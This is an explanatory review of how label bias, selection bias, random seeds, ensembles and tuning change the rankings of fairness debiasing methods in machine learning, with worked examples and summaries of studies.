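The calculations above treat the recorded label as the truth. This assumption fails under label bias, where the recorded label differs from what the user wants to predict and the error depends on the group. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. The health system had historically spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

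Selection bias occurs when the sample does not represent the population, even though the labels may be right. Favier and colleagues give the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example. A tax administration's fraud-detection system led to false accusations against thousands of parents. The system's data relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have reported people of other nationalities more readily than Dutch people.

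Favier and colleagues assume that there is a fair world behind the data, which a biased process then distorts. In their model of label bias, the process changes a label with a probability that depends only on the true label and the group. In their model of selection bias, the process keeps a record with a probability that depends on the same two things. The odds of a favourable label in a group then change by a constant factor:

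observed odds = true odds × P(keep a favourable record) / P(keep an unfavourable record)

Suppose a dataset has 100 men and 100 women, and 30 people in each group deserve the favourable label. If label bias gives ten of these 30 women the unfavourable label, the women's base rate falls from 30% to 20%. If selection bias instead removes 15 of the 30 women, 15 of the remaining 85 women have the favourable label, so the base rate falls to about 18%. The two datasets have similar gaps between men and women but need different repairs, because the first contains ten wrong labels and the second is missing 15 records.

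Reweighing suits the second dataset better because it changes how much each record counts, which partly reverses the selection. But it does not recover the original data. Both groups would have a weighted base rate of 45/185, or about 24%, when the true rate is 30%. Massaging, another pre-processing method, changes the labels of people near the decision boundary. It suits the first dataset better, provided it changes the right people's labels.

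A biased label can also rank methods in the wrong order. Continue with the ten mislabelled women, and suppose that method M reproduces the recorded labels exactly while method N recovers the true ones:

| | Accuracy, recorded labels | Equalized odds difference, recorded labels | Accuracy, true labels | Equalized odds difference, true labels | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
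| M | 100% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| N | 95% | 0.125 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

M is more accurate and has the smaller equalized odds difference on the recorded labels, but N is better on both metrics on the true labels. N has the smaller demographic parity difference in either case because that metric does not use labels.

In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) found the same division between measures in experiments with real records. They treated education datasets with nearly equal pass rates for men and women as fair, then added bias of a known type and strength. They trained three kinds of model, with and without eight pre- and post-processing methods, and tested each on both the biased and original versions of the test data. Label bias distorted accuracy and equalized odds difference but left demographic parity difference unchanged.

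Selection bias distorted every measure, though never as much as the most severe label bias did. The direction of the distortion depended on who was missing from the data. When weaker members of the disadvantaged group were less likely to appear, as when only well-qualified women apply for a job, models looked fairer on demographic parity than they were. When the selection process removed successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other group, the disadvantaged group appeared to fare worse than it did.

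*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) reports a real reversal of the kind in the table. It compares five strategies for choosing which additional examples to label, and measures the gap in accuracy between men and women. Uncertainty sampling was the fairest of the five on the observed labels, but the least fair when measured against what the labels were supposed to represent. These are strategies for collecting data, but anyone who picks a debiasing method by its score on observed labels runs the same risk.

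Checking a model's calibration doesn't remove the risk. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the favourable label. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), as the label bias increased, a model stayed calibrated against the biased label but became steadily less calibrated against the true label.

A more direct check requires data with both kinds of label. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) presented a dataset with both the decisions people deserved and the decisions made by people biased against men. ABCFair, by Defrance and colleagues, uses similar data. Its SchoolPerformance dataset has 856 records, with people's guesses about how students would do at school and the students' actual results. ABCFair trains methods on the guesses and tests them on the results, which are probably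 less biased, though not free of bias. According to Legast and colleagues, both teams found in experiments that some methods that do well on biased labels do worse on fair ones. But datasets with both labels are rare and usually small, so they cannot yet support a detailed ranking.

### Whether the type of bias changes the best method

In the experiments by Legast and colleagues, the effectiveness of debiasing methods differed clearly between types of bias, and it also varied with the strength of the bias and the distribution of the data. *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (2025), an earlier and smaller study by the same three researchers, reached a similar conclusion for reweighing, massaging and removal of the protected attribute. Knowing only that a dataset has a gap of 0.20 is therefore not enough to choose a method.

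Legast and colleagues also found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they tested models on the original data. That result depends on their assumption that the original data, with its nearly equal pass rates, was fair, so it may not apply to Adult. If the gap between 31% and 11% came entirely from errors in the records, the 10-point loss of accuracy under parity would come from those errors too. But if the women in the data really did earn less, the labels are accurate and the loss is real, even if discrimination caused the lower earnings. We cannot tell from the data alone which is true.

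In a simulation in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026), the ranking of five lending policies changed with the type of bias. The simulation follows 20,000 artificial loan applicants over a series of decision rounds and measures each policy's fairness against true repayment. Without bias, the policies performed similarly. One policy, which accounts for the estimated gains and losses on loans it refuses, ranked well on fairness when the bias affected the labels. It ranked worst when the recorded salary was a distorted version of the real one, because the distortion carried over into its estimates.

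Rankings by the gap in accuracy between groups also depended on whether the bias was in applicants' real repayment or only in the record of it. The simplest policy did best when past discrimination had changed real repayment. When only the record was wrong, the policy that estimates the value of refused loans brought the gap close to zero. Rankings by profit were far more stable, with the same policy first in nearly every condition. Lee and colleagues tested rules for granting loans over time, so their results don't show which standard debiasing method suits which bias. But every applicant came from the same simulator, so differences in subject matter or data collection cannot explain the reversals.

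### How large the gap is to begin with

Debiasing has more room to help where the unmitigated model has a large gap. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested this with one method, Fairlearn's version of group-specific thresholds. The study includes eight evaluations in domains such as criminal justice, income, lending, medicine and education, with two or three models in each, for a total of 21 model-domain pairs.

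With demographic parity as the target, the thresholds reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 pairs that started above 0.2. They increased it in 3 of the 4 pairs that started below 0.05. The remaining three pairs all came from a survey of medical spending, and the gap narrowed in two of them. All five exceptions among the large gaps disappear when Narla changes the way of measuring or fitting:

| Data and model | Change in demographic parity difference | Change after the check | Check |
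|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 | groups of at least 30 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 | groups of at least 30 |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 | groups of at least 30 |
| Folktables, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 | groups of at least 30 |
| Student Performance, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.235 → 0.007 | thresholds from held-out data |

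The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one person's prediction could determine the highest or lowest group selection rate, and therefore the fairness result for the whole test set. Narla therefore repeated the measurement without groups of fewer than 30 people, which kept more than 99% of the records.

The last exception has a different cause. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the records that trained the model. The random forest classified all of them correctly, so its scores on them were a poor guide to its scores for new people. Choosing the thresholds on separate records solved the problem for the random forest, but gave smaller improvements for logistic regression and gradient boosting in the four cases that Narla checked.

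After these checks, the evidence that thresholds reduce large gaps is fairly strong, although five of the 14 pairs use the same law-school records. If we count those records once, the original result is 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version of them we keep.

The evidence that thresholds harm near-fair models is much weaker. One of the three increases was from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two came from one dataset of agricultural loans, in which the groups are types of business. Gradient boosting predicted default for about 2% of these businesses without the thresholds, and for between 16% and 19% with them, depending on the type. The demographic parity difference rose from 0.009 to 0.031, but the ratio of the predicted default rate for partnerships to that for corporations moved closer to equality, from 0.65 to 1.04. The rates rose so much partly because the thresholds maximised balanced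 accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, while the original model used the standard cut-off. Narla did not run a model that changed only the cut-off objective, so we cannot separate the effect of that objective from the effect of debiasing.

An experiment with another method, the Meta-Algorithm, gives mixed support for the pattern. In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) ran it at a range of strengths on Adult, COMPAS and Student Performance, a dataset from two Portuguese schools. For sex on Student Performance, the unmitigated model was already close to perfect on demographic parity and equal opportunity, and no setting improved on it. For age on the same data, the initial demographic parity difference was large, and even the weakest setting removed much of it. But on Adult, the method generally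 improved the group fairness measures even though the initial gaps were small. On COMPAS, low and middle settings made these measures worse, and they recovered only at high settings, where accuracy fell sharply.

A small initial gap is therefore a reason to include the unmitigated model as a serious competitor. It is little help in predicting which debiasing method would win, because Narla and this team each tested only one method.

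### Whether a benchmark resembles the data at hand

The three most popular datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, all have serious faults. Legast and colleagues note that Adult and German Credit are old, and that coding mistakes in German Credit make it impossible to recover the borrowers' sex. Ranking methods by the gap between "men" and "women" on that dataset therefore compares groups that don't match the borrowers' sex. They also cite *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), by Michelle Bao and colleagues, on label bias in COMPAS, where the label depends on who came back into contact with the police and courts. *Retiring Adult* (2021), by Frances Ding and colleagues, introduced Folktables as a replacement for Adult.

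Alternative datasets are hard to find. Legast and colleagues searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for tabular classification tasks in which the outcome is good or bad for the person concerned. They found 22, including 14 from the United States and three from Europe. Only Student Performance was European, recent enough and freely available, and it has almost no gap between the sexes. Its gap by age is larger, but older students have often failed before, and many people would consider past failure a legitimate predictor of exam results.

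A user who wants to know whether a published ranking is relevant can start with the numbers that Simson and colleagues compute for every dataset in FairGround. Their free Python package contains the code. The most useful comparisons are:

- the size of each group and its base rate, which determine the minimum cost of demographic parity;
- the AUC with which the other columns predict the protected attribute;
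- the number of records, and the number and types of columns after encoding;
- the share of missing values in each group.

The gap of an unmitigated model also matters when comparing datasets, and the benchmark closest in subject may have a very different gap. The lender in the earlier example has a demographic parity difference of 0.33. The baseline gap between the sexes was 0.18 on Adult, the income dataset, but only 0.02 on the credit-card default data used by Li and colleagues. Adult is therefore probably the better guide to a method's effect on a large gap, even though the credit-card data seems closer in subject.

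Other differences can be found only by reading the documentation. A lender usually learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan, so its records have a selection problem that a census survey doesn't. A benchmark that merges all minority groups into one cannot show how a method treats each of them.

No study has established how similar two datasets must be for a ranking to carry over, and a shared origin doesn't guarantee that it will. Simson and colleagues selected 22 scenarios for their disagreement with one another, and these include three versions of COMPAS, three of German Credit, and two of a Folktables task on public health insurance. The two Folktables versions have the same protected attribute and number of columns, but one has 1.1 million records and the other 174,000. However, the scenarios were selected by average correlations, so two versions of a dataset may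 still agree with each other.

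## Why the order changes from one random seed to another

Two debiasing methods can swap places even when the dataset, the protected attribute and the fairness measure all stay the same. Running the same code with a new seed may be enough. Four kinds of chance can cause this, and a researcher isolates each one by changing it while holding the others fixed:

| Source of variation | What the researcher changes | What stays fixed |
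|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | the sample of test records | the trained model |
| People in the training set | the sample of training records | the test records and the seed |
| Randomness in training | the initial weights and the order of the records | the split |
| Randomness inside the debiasing method | the method's own seed | the split and, for post-processing, the trained model |

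A new random split changes the first two at once, and in many comparisons researchers change the seed along with the split, as Simson and colleagues did. To vary the people without collecting new data, researchers often use a bootstrap, which draws existing records at random and can draw the same one more than once.

A larger test set reduces only the first kind of variation, and extra training runs reduce only the variation from randomness in training.

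### The sampling error of a fairness gap

Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay in each of two groups, so its true equal opportunity difference is zero. The test set contains 50 repayers from the smaller group and 500 from the larger one. If a group has *n* repayers and a true positive rate of *t*, the measured rate has a variance of *t*(1 − *t*)/*n*. The two groups contain different people, so their variances add up:

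standard error of the gap = √[*t*₁(1 − *t*₁)/*n*₁ + *t*₂(1 − *t*₂)/*n*₂] = √(0.16/50 + 0.16/500) ≈ 0.059

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. Nearly all of it comes from the 50 repayers in the smaller group. Adding more people to the larger group could not reduce it below 0.057. Accuracy is much less noisy because it is calculated from every record. With 2,000 people in the test set and an accuracy of 80%, its standard error is √(0.16/2000), or about 0.009.

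Fairness measures also ignore the direction of the gap, which biases them upward. Sampling error is equally likely to favour either group, but an error in either direction counts as a positive gap. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model with no true gap will show an average gap of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times the standard error, or about 0.05 here.

This bias nearly disappears when the true gap is large. A true gap of 0.10 shows up as 0.102 on average, but a true gap of 0.05 shows up as 0.063. Small test groups therefore make the best methods look more alike than they are. A method that has removed the gap completely and one that has left a gap of 0.05 will differ by only 0.016 in their average scores.

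Sampling errors also put methods in the wrong order. If we test these two methods on separate samples of this size, the worse one will have the smaller measured gap about 40% of the time. Testing both on the same people helps only a little. Even if the two methods' sampling errors were always identical, the worse method would still have the smaller measured gap about a third of the time. For example, suppose the second method's true positive rate is 0.05 higher in the smaller group, and the sample makes that group's rate look 0.04 too low under both methods. The first method, which has no true gap, then shows a gap of 0.04, and the second shows 0.01.

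More groups make the problem worse, because the usual formulas subtract the lowest rate from the highest. If every group has 50 repayers and a true rate of 0.8, the average measured gap is about 0.06 with two groups and 0.12 with four. This is one reason leaving out very small groups changed Narla's results on COMPAS so much.

### Repeating the split

The 2019 comparison by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues found that both fairness and accuracy varied widely from one data split to another. *FairPrep* (2019), which describes a software framework for such comparisons, reports a failed attempt to reproduce those exact results, but its own experiments with default settings showed similar variability.

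A new split changes both the training data and the test data, and both changes make results for small groups vary more. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles* that a model's predictions are less stable for an underrepresented group because the model has fewer examples to learn from. They also note that fairness measures tend to vary more than accuracy does.

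The gap between two groups can reverse direction from one run to another. In one run reported in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the false positive rate was 21.4% for white people and 17.9% for non-white people. In another run of the same experiment, it was 16.1% for white people and 16.9% for non-white people. A debiasing method that corrects whichever gap it finds would push in opposite directions in these two runs. The error rate fluctuated among the models trained within each split, but its average varied little from split to split.

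### Training the same model twice

Training a neural network adds randomness even when the split is fixed. The network starts from random weights, and in each of many passes through the training data, called epochs, the software shuffles the records and divides them into batches. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of the initial weights and the shuffling separately. They used one split throughout and trained small networks to predict high income from Folktables data, with sex as the protected attribute. They varied both the initial weights and the order of the records in 50 runs, only the weights in another 50, and only the order in another 50.

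When both the data order and the initial weights changed, the average odds difference ranged from roughly 6% to 9%, while the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, varied by less than one percentage point. The average odds difference varied about as widely when only the data order changed, but much less when only the initial weights changed.

Ganesh and colleagues then followed the runs from epoch 100 to epoch 300. When two runs had the same data order but different initial weights, their gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they had the same initial weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The pattern was similar for an employment task and for photographs of celebrities, and when fairness was measured by demographic parity or equal opportunity.

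The order of the training batches matters because the most recent ones strongly influence the model. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved versions of the income network from different runs and epochs and trained each a little longer on the same sequence of batches. The fairness gaps of these versions became similar well before the end of one epoch. Women with high incomes, the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, were affected most. The share of them whose prediction changed at least once during the later epochs was almost twice as high as in any other group.

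As a result, the gap can change considerably from one epoch to the next, even after accuracy has settled. So two researchers who stop training an epoch apart may rank the same methods differently. Fairness still varied widely between runs when Ganesh and colleagues debiased their models with reweighing or either of two in-processing methods.

The order of the training data can affect fairness about as much as a debiasing method does. In one experiment, Ganesh and colleagues trained finished networks for one more epoch, arranging the records so that the last batches contained equal numbers of women with high and low incomes. The network trained without debiasing became about as fair as networks trained with common debiasing methods. When the last batches contained three low-income women for every high-income woman, it became less fair than before. If a researcher compares one run of a debiasing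 method with one run of the baseline, the result may therefore depend as much on the order of the data in the last epoch as on the method.

A researcher can estimate how large this variation is from a single training run by saving the model after each epoch. Ganesh and colleagues found that the fairness gaps at epochs 100 to 300 of one run were distributed much like the final gaps of 200 separate runs. The estimate leaves out the variation between splits, and it applies only to models that learn from shuffled batches.

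### A speech model trained with six seeds

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, September 2026) compares the effect of the seed with that of a deliberate design choice, the level of audio compression. The researchers adapted a speech recognition model at five compression levels, and trained it with six seeds at the standard level. Compression isn't a debiasing method, but it could plausibly affect groups differently, because less detailed audio may reduce accuracy most on the speech the model already recognizes least well.

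With 460 hours of training speech, the gaps between groups varied more across seeds than across compression levels for 23 of 30 combinations of demographic characteristic and fairness measure. Ginjala and colleagues had chosen the ethnicity gap in advance as their main result. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in that gap and compression for 8%, but for gender and age, compression accounted for about 90%.

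The seed mattered much less when the team trained on 960 hours of more varied speech. Its effect exceeded that of compression in only 6 of the 30 combinations. More data alone may not explain this, because the variation between seeds grew when the team increased the training set from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech.

This study also separates training randomness from test sampling. For Black speakers, the error rate differed by 4.7 percentage points between the best and worst seeds, while the 95% bootstrap interval for a single run was only 1.8 points wide. When the team enlarged the test set for accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for the gap became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. A paper that reports only the bootstrap interval of one run can therefore look precise even if its result would not hold with another seed.

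All the runs started from the same weights, so the initial weights cannot explain the differences. Switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, left 78% of the spread in the ethnicity gap. The order of the data is the most likely remaining cause, which would agree with what Ganesh and colleagues found. But Ginjala and colleagues did not force the software to repeat its calculations exactly, so differences in those calculations may cause part of the spread.

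Ordinary validation would have missed the problem. Error rates on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data differed by only 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On a more varied public collection they differed by 8.6 points, and the seed that did best on the first set did worst on the second.

### Different results from the same seed

Fixing the seed doesn't always make two runs identical. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which they add them. When a graphics processor spreads the work over thousands of parallel calculations, that order can change from run to run. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow during training.

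To measure how much fairness varied between identical training runs, Qian, Pham and colleagues, in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), trained image classifiers with 22 debiasing methods and five baselines, running each one 16 times with the same data, settings and seed. In the most extreme case, a method that adds a penalty to the training loss, the demographic parity difference ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. The paper's figure of "12.6% fairness variance" is the gap between these best and worst runs in percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.9 points. For some other methods and measures, the 16 runs differed by less than 0.1 points.

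If the runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, the best of ten will be about 4.5 points better than the average. Someone who publishes that run can report a clear improvement without having changed the method.

Such differences can make a harmful method look helpful. Bias amplification measures how far a model exaggerates associations between group and label. One adversarial method increased it from an average of 7.4% to 8.7%. But one run with the method scored 6.1% and one baseline run scored 7.8%, so a researcher who saw only those two runs would have concluded that the method reduced bias amplification.

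Qian and colleagues found that such a mistake was possible in 14 of their 154 comparisons between a method and its baseline. The method's range overlapped the baseline's in 34 comparisons. In the other 120, any single pair of runs would have given the same order. Software differences can overturn a close comparison, but most of these comparisons were not that close. The figures exclude the additional variation from changing the seed or the split. Qian and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning and found that only about a third had used several runs.

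### Chance inside the debiasing method

Some debiasing methods make random decisions after training. Methods that use group-specific thresholds may flip a coin to decide a case, and exponentiated gradient picks at random from a mixture of models. Someone who fixes the underlying model's seed may forget to fix the debiasing method's seed too.

Narla ran into this problem with ThresholdOptimizer, Fairlearn's version of group-specific thresholds. Repeated runs gave different results, even though every classifier had a fixed seed, because the prediction function has a separate seed setting that Narla had left empty. After Narla supplied a seed in all 22 calls to the function, two complete runs gave the same value for every measure.

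The coin flips can noticeably change a small group's true positive rate. Suppose they decide the outcome for ten of the 50 repayers in the earlier example, each with a probability of one half. The number accepted then has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.25), or about 1.6 people, which corresponds to 0.03 in the true positive rate. A fixed seed makes the published figure repeatable, but that figure still depends on one set of flips. A researcher can remove this noise from a comparison by adding up each person's probability of acceptance instead of flipping the coins, although the applicants would still get a random decision.

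### Where the seed matters little

Two other studies from 2026 found that seeds had little effect. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested methods that make a model's internal representations of people similar across groups, to hide the protected attribute. Marginal alignment matches the groups as a whole, while conditional alignment matches only people with the same true label. The researchers first widened the difference in base rates by removing half of the records with the positive label, such as high income on Adult or reoffending on COMPAS, from the group in which that label was less common. They then compared both methods with an unmitigated baseline on five tabular datasets, using three seeds.

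They report that variation between seeds was small compared with the differences between methods on every dataset except Communities and Crime, which had only 400 test records. The individual results support this for demographic parity. With every seed on all five datasets, marginal alignment had the smallest demographic parity difference, conditional alignment the next smallest and the baseline the largest. On Dutch census data, marginal alignment reduced the difference from 0.30 to 0.01 or less with every seed.

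The order on equalized odds difference was less stable. Each cell below gives the results for the baseline, marginal alignment and conditional alignment, in that order:

| Dataset | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.05, 0.28, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.32, 0.06 | 0.05, 0.33, 0.06 |
| Adult | 0.30, 0.37, 0.41 | 0.27, 0.43, 0.41 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.48 |
| COMPAS | 0.13, 0.13, 0.12 | 0.16, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.15, 0.09, 0.12 |
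| Communities and Crime | 0.18, 0.35, 0.18 | 0.23, 0.27, 0.28 | 0.19, 0.23, 0.31 |

Small variation between seeds is enough to reorder methods whose results are only 0.01 or 0.02 apart. Parikh and colleagues describe the variation on Adult and COMPAS as small, yet the order changes on both. On COMPAS, conditional alignment comes first with one seed and marginal alignment with the other two. The order never changes on the Dutch data, but it does on Communities and Crime, where marginal alignment is last with the first seed and conditional alignment is last with the other two.

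The figures for conditional alignment need some caution because those for Adult average 0.43, while the paper's main results give 0.08 for the same method and dataset. The two sets may come from different settings. Three seeds are also too few to measure the spread well.

The other study found almost no variation between seeds. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which students at an Ontario college would complete their programmes, and applied six post-processing methods to its predictions. They ran one of these methods with 20 seeds. When the protected attribute was gender or residency, every group's results were the same each time. For age, only the results for students of unknown age changed, and none of their rates moved by more than 0.005.

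This experiment kept the trained model and the data split fixed and varied only the randomness inside the debiasing method. The seed affected only an auxiliary logistic regression, which reaches nearly the same solution from any starting point. The method also changed very few of the 42,138 test predictions: 706 for residency, 86 or 87 for age, and none for gender, so the gender results could not differ between seeds.

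The same study shows that a result can be uncertain even when the seed has no effect on it. The test set contained 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown. After debiasing, their true positive rate was 0.667 with all 20 seeds, but the 95% bootstrap interval ran from 0.44 to 0.88. The published rates imply that only 18 of these students completed their programmes, which gives a standard error of 0.11 by the formula for sampling error. Another set of students could easily have produced a very different rate.

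These results don't contradict the studies that found large effects. Parikh and colleagues compared methods with very different effects on demographic parity, so a change of a few hundredths between seeds could not reorder them. McConvey and colleagues left out the sources of randomness that mattered most in the other experiments. Seeds are most likely to change a ranking when the methods are close together, the smallest group has few people with the relevant label, and the model is a neural network trained on shuffled batches. Many published differences are small enough for a new seed to change the ranking. In the FairGround experiments, many differences from baseline were 0.01 or less, while the standard error in the lending example was 0.059.

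### Stable averages can hide unstable decisions

A fairness measure can stay the same while many individual decisions change. Suppose two models each approve 40 of the 50 repayers in a group, and no repayer is refused by both. Both models have a true positive rate of 0.80, but they make different decisions for 20 of the 50 people.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this instability with what they call self-consistency. It is the probability that two models trained on different samples of the same data will make the same prediction for a person. If *B*₀ out of *B* models predict one class and *B*₁ predict the other, the estimate is

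self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / [*B*(*B* − 1)].

Self-consistency is the probability that two models chosen at random make the same prediction for a person. With 100 models, it equals 1 if they all agree, 0.82 if they split 90 to 10, and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With an even split, the person's outcome depends entirely on which model the user happens to deploy. Self-consistency doesn't depend on the true label, so a high value doesn't mean the prediction is correct.

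Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on bootstrap samples of COMPAS and repeated the experiment on ten splits. For about half of the defendants in the test data, no more than 82 of the 101 models agreed on the prediction (a self-consistency below 0.7). For nearly a quarter, the models were split almost evenly. The average gaps in error rates between racial groups were still fairly small, and self-consistency was almost the same in each group. On Adult, most predictions were much more consistent, but those for men were less consistent than those for women.

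Cooper and colleagues ran similar experiments on a range of datasets and concluded that, after accounting for variation between models, most fairness benchmarks are close to fair before any debiasing. Earlier papers may have started from a single model with an unusually large gap and then attributed the reduction in that gap to a debiasing method. If the average gap on a dataset is already close to zero, a ranking of methods on that dataset mostly reflects chance.

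This is a serious challenge to rankings based on error rates, but it doesn't apply to every fairness measure. Training more models will not remove a demographic parity difference that comes from unequal base rates, as on Adult. Other experiments have found large gaps in error rates. Li and colleagues' unmitigated models, for example, had an average equal opportunity difference of 0.236 between racial groups on COMPAS. Differences in the models, features or group definitions may explain the disagreement. Anyone using one of these benchmarks should therefore check the baseline's average gap over many runs before testing debiasing methods.

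### Whether ensembles steady the results

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, so the peculiarities of any one model matter less. In bagging, each model trains on a different random sample of the training data, and the ensemble usually predicts by majority vote. Cooper and colleagues added a rule that the ensemble makes no prediction when its members disagree too much, which increased both self-consistency and accuracy. Some gain in accuracy is expected because the rule leaves out many of the hardest cases. Someone still has to decide those cases, and if most of them come from one group, that group will face most of the delay or extra scrutiny.

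Feffer and colleagues tested whether ensembles also make the results of debiasing methods more stable. They made ten methods from AIF360 compatible with four types of ensemble, but left two of the post-processing methods out of the experiments for technical reasons. The four types were bagging; boosting, in which each new model is trained to correct the errors of earlier ones; voting among different kinds of model; and stacking, in which a final model learns how to combine the others' predictions. Their 13 datasets ranged from 118 to 48,842 records.

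The ensembles often made both accuracy and group fairness more stable across splits, which can make it easier to see which method is best on a given dataset. They only occasionally achieved a better combination of fairness and accuracy as well. The best pairing of ensemble and debiasing method still depended on the dataset and on what the user wanted to optimise, so Feffer and colleagues provide a decision diagram instead of recommending one combination.

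Ensembles also cannot reduce the sampling error of the test set. Suppose training randomness gives a fairness gap a standard deviation of 0.03, and test sampling gives it one of 0.06. The combined standard deviation is √(0.03² + 0.06²), or about 0.067. An ensemble that removed all the training randomness would lower this only to 0.06. For a dataset with a very small group, more test data would help far more than a larger ensemble.

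Voting can also create a gap that none of the individual models has. Suppose three models each approve 30% of group A and 30% of group B, so each has a demographic parity difference of zero. In group A they all approve the same people, while in group B no two approve the same person. A majority vote then approves 30% of group A and nobody in group B. Real models will rarely disagree this neatly, but the example shows why unequal self-consistency matters. A researcher who debiases the members of an ensemble separately must still measure the fairness of their combined decisions and compare it with that of an unmitigated ensemble of the same kind.

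## Tuning each method equally, and whether a winner then emerges

A debiasing method can lose a comparison because the researcher tuned it less carefully than the other methods or paired it with a weaker model. If these differences caused most of the changes in rank, a winner should emerge once every method is tuned with equal care and paired with an equally strong model.

### The same settings for every method

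The Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*, 2023), by Han, Chi and colleagues, tried to compare in-processing methods on equal terms. They note that the accuracies reported for Adult differed by up to 17 percentage points between papers, and blame differences in data preparation and splits. They therefore prepared all the data in the same way and used one training schedule for every method. The benchmark covers 14 datasets, ten tabular and four of photographs, and took 45,079 training runs. Within each dataset, they varied the seed, the split and the control parameter, which took 10 values for LAFTR and 15 for HSIC.

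To find the best method overall, Han and colleagues divided each method's accuracy and fairness scores by those of an unmitigated network and plotted all the datasets together. HSIC had the best trade-off, although it did less well on photographs. For most methods, a higher control parameter made the model fairer. Adversarial debiasing was hard to control this way, and its results were scattered without a clear pattern.

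A training setting may suit one method better than another, so using the same setting for all can favour one by accident. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh and colleagues reran the benchmark's code on seven tabular datasets, testing seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size on each. On Adult, the batch size ranged from 128 to 4,096, the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, and the network from one small layer to four layers. They also varied the seed and tried three values of each control parameter.

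On Adult, HSIC had the better trade-offs with the benchmark's settings, but DiffDP and Prejudice Remover did as well or better with different ones. DiffDP adds a penalty for the demographic parity difference to the training loss, and Prejudice Remover penalises the information that predictions carry about the protected attribute. The order changed most with a batch size of 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.1, which someone might choose to finish training quickly. Most of the methods that had done well elsewhere did not converge, while adversarial debiasing and LAFTR achieved good fairness scores. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer also gets a good fairness score, so these results don't prove that the two methods are better under those conditions.

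People normally tune a method before deploying it, so Ganesh and colleagues also compared the methods at their best. They pooled each method's runs from all settings and seeds and kept only the Pareto front. Several methods were now competitive on almost every dataset. DiffDP, Prejudice Remover and HSIC had excellent trade-offs on Adult, and all seven methods were competitive on German Credit.

These fronts probably make the methods look more alike than they are. A front built from many runs keeps the luckiest ones, and the benchmark has no validation split for choosing them. German Credit is especially weak evidence. When Han and colleagues trained an unmitigated network ten times on it, the demographic parity difference between age groups averaged 12.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6.0. With that much noise, seven methods could overlap even if some were better than others.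 On Adult, the difference between racial groups also averaged 12.2 points, but the standard deviation was only 0.7, so the result there deserves more weight. It suggests that tuning removes HSIC's lead and that no other method takes it.

Tan and colleagues tuned their image classifiers more thoroughly, searching over two optimisers, the learning rate, the weight decay and each method's hyperparameters. They warn that using the same settings for every method can bias a comparison. No method dominated even after this search, so unequal tuning cannot fully explain why rankings change.

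### Untuned baselines

Poor tuning may also explain some of the variation between splits. *FairPrep* examined the code of the 2019 comparison by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues and found two faults. Friedler's team had tuned the debiasing methods but not the ordinary classifiers that pre- and post-processing methods depend on. They had also chosen hyperparameters by their results on the test data, which overstates how well a method would work on new people.

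FairPrep tested the effect of tuning on German Credit. It split the dataset's 1,000 borrowers into training (70%), validation (10%) and test (20%) sets with 16 different seeds, and trained logistic regression and decision trees with and without tuning. Tuning searched 12 settings for logistic regression and 72 for decision trees. The study combined these models with reweighing, the Disparate Impact Remover at two strengths, and two post-processing methods, for 1,344 runs in total. In many cases, tuning raised accuracy and reduced the spread of the fairness results.

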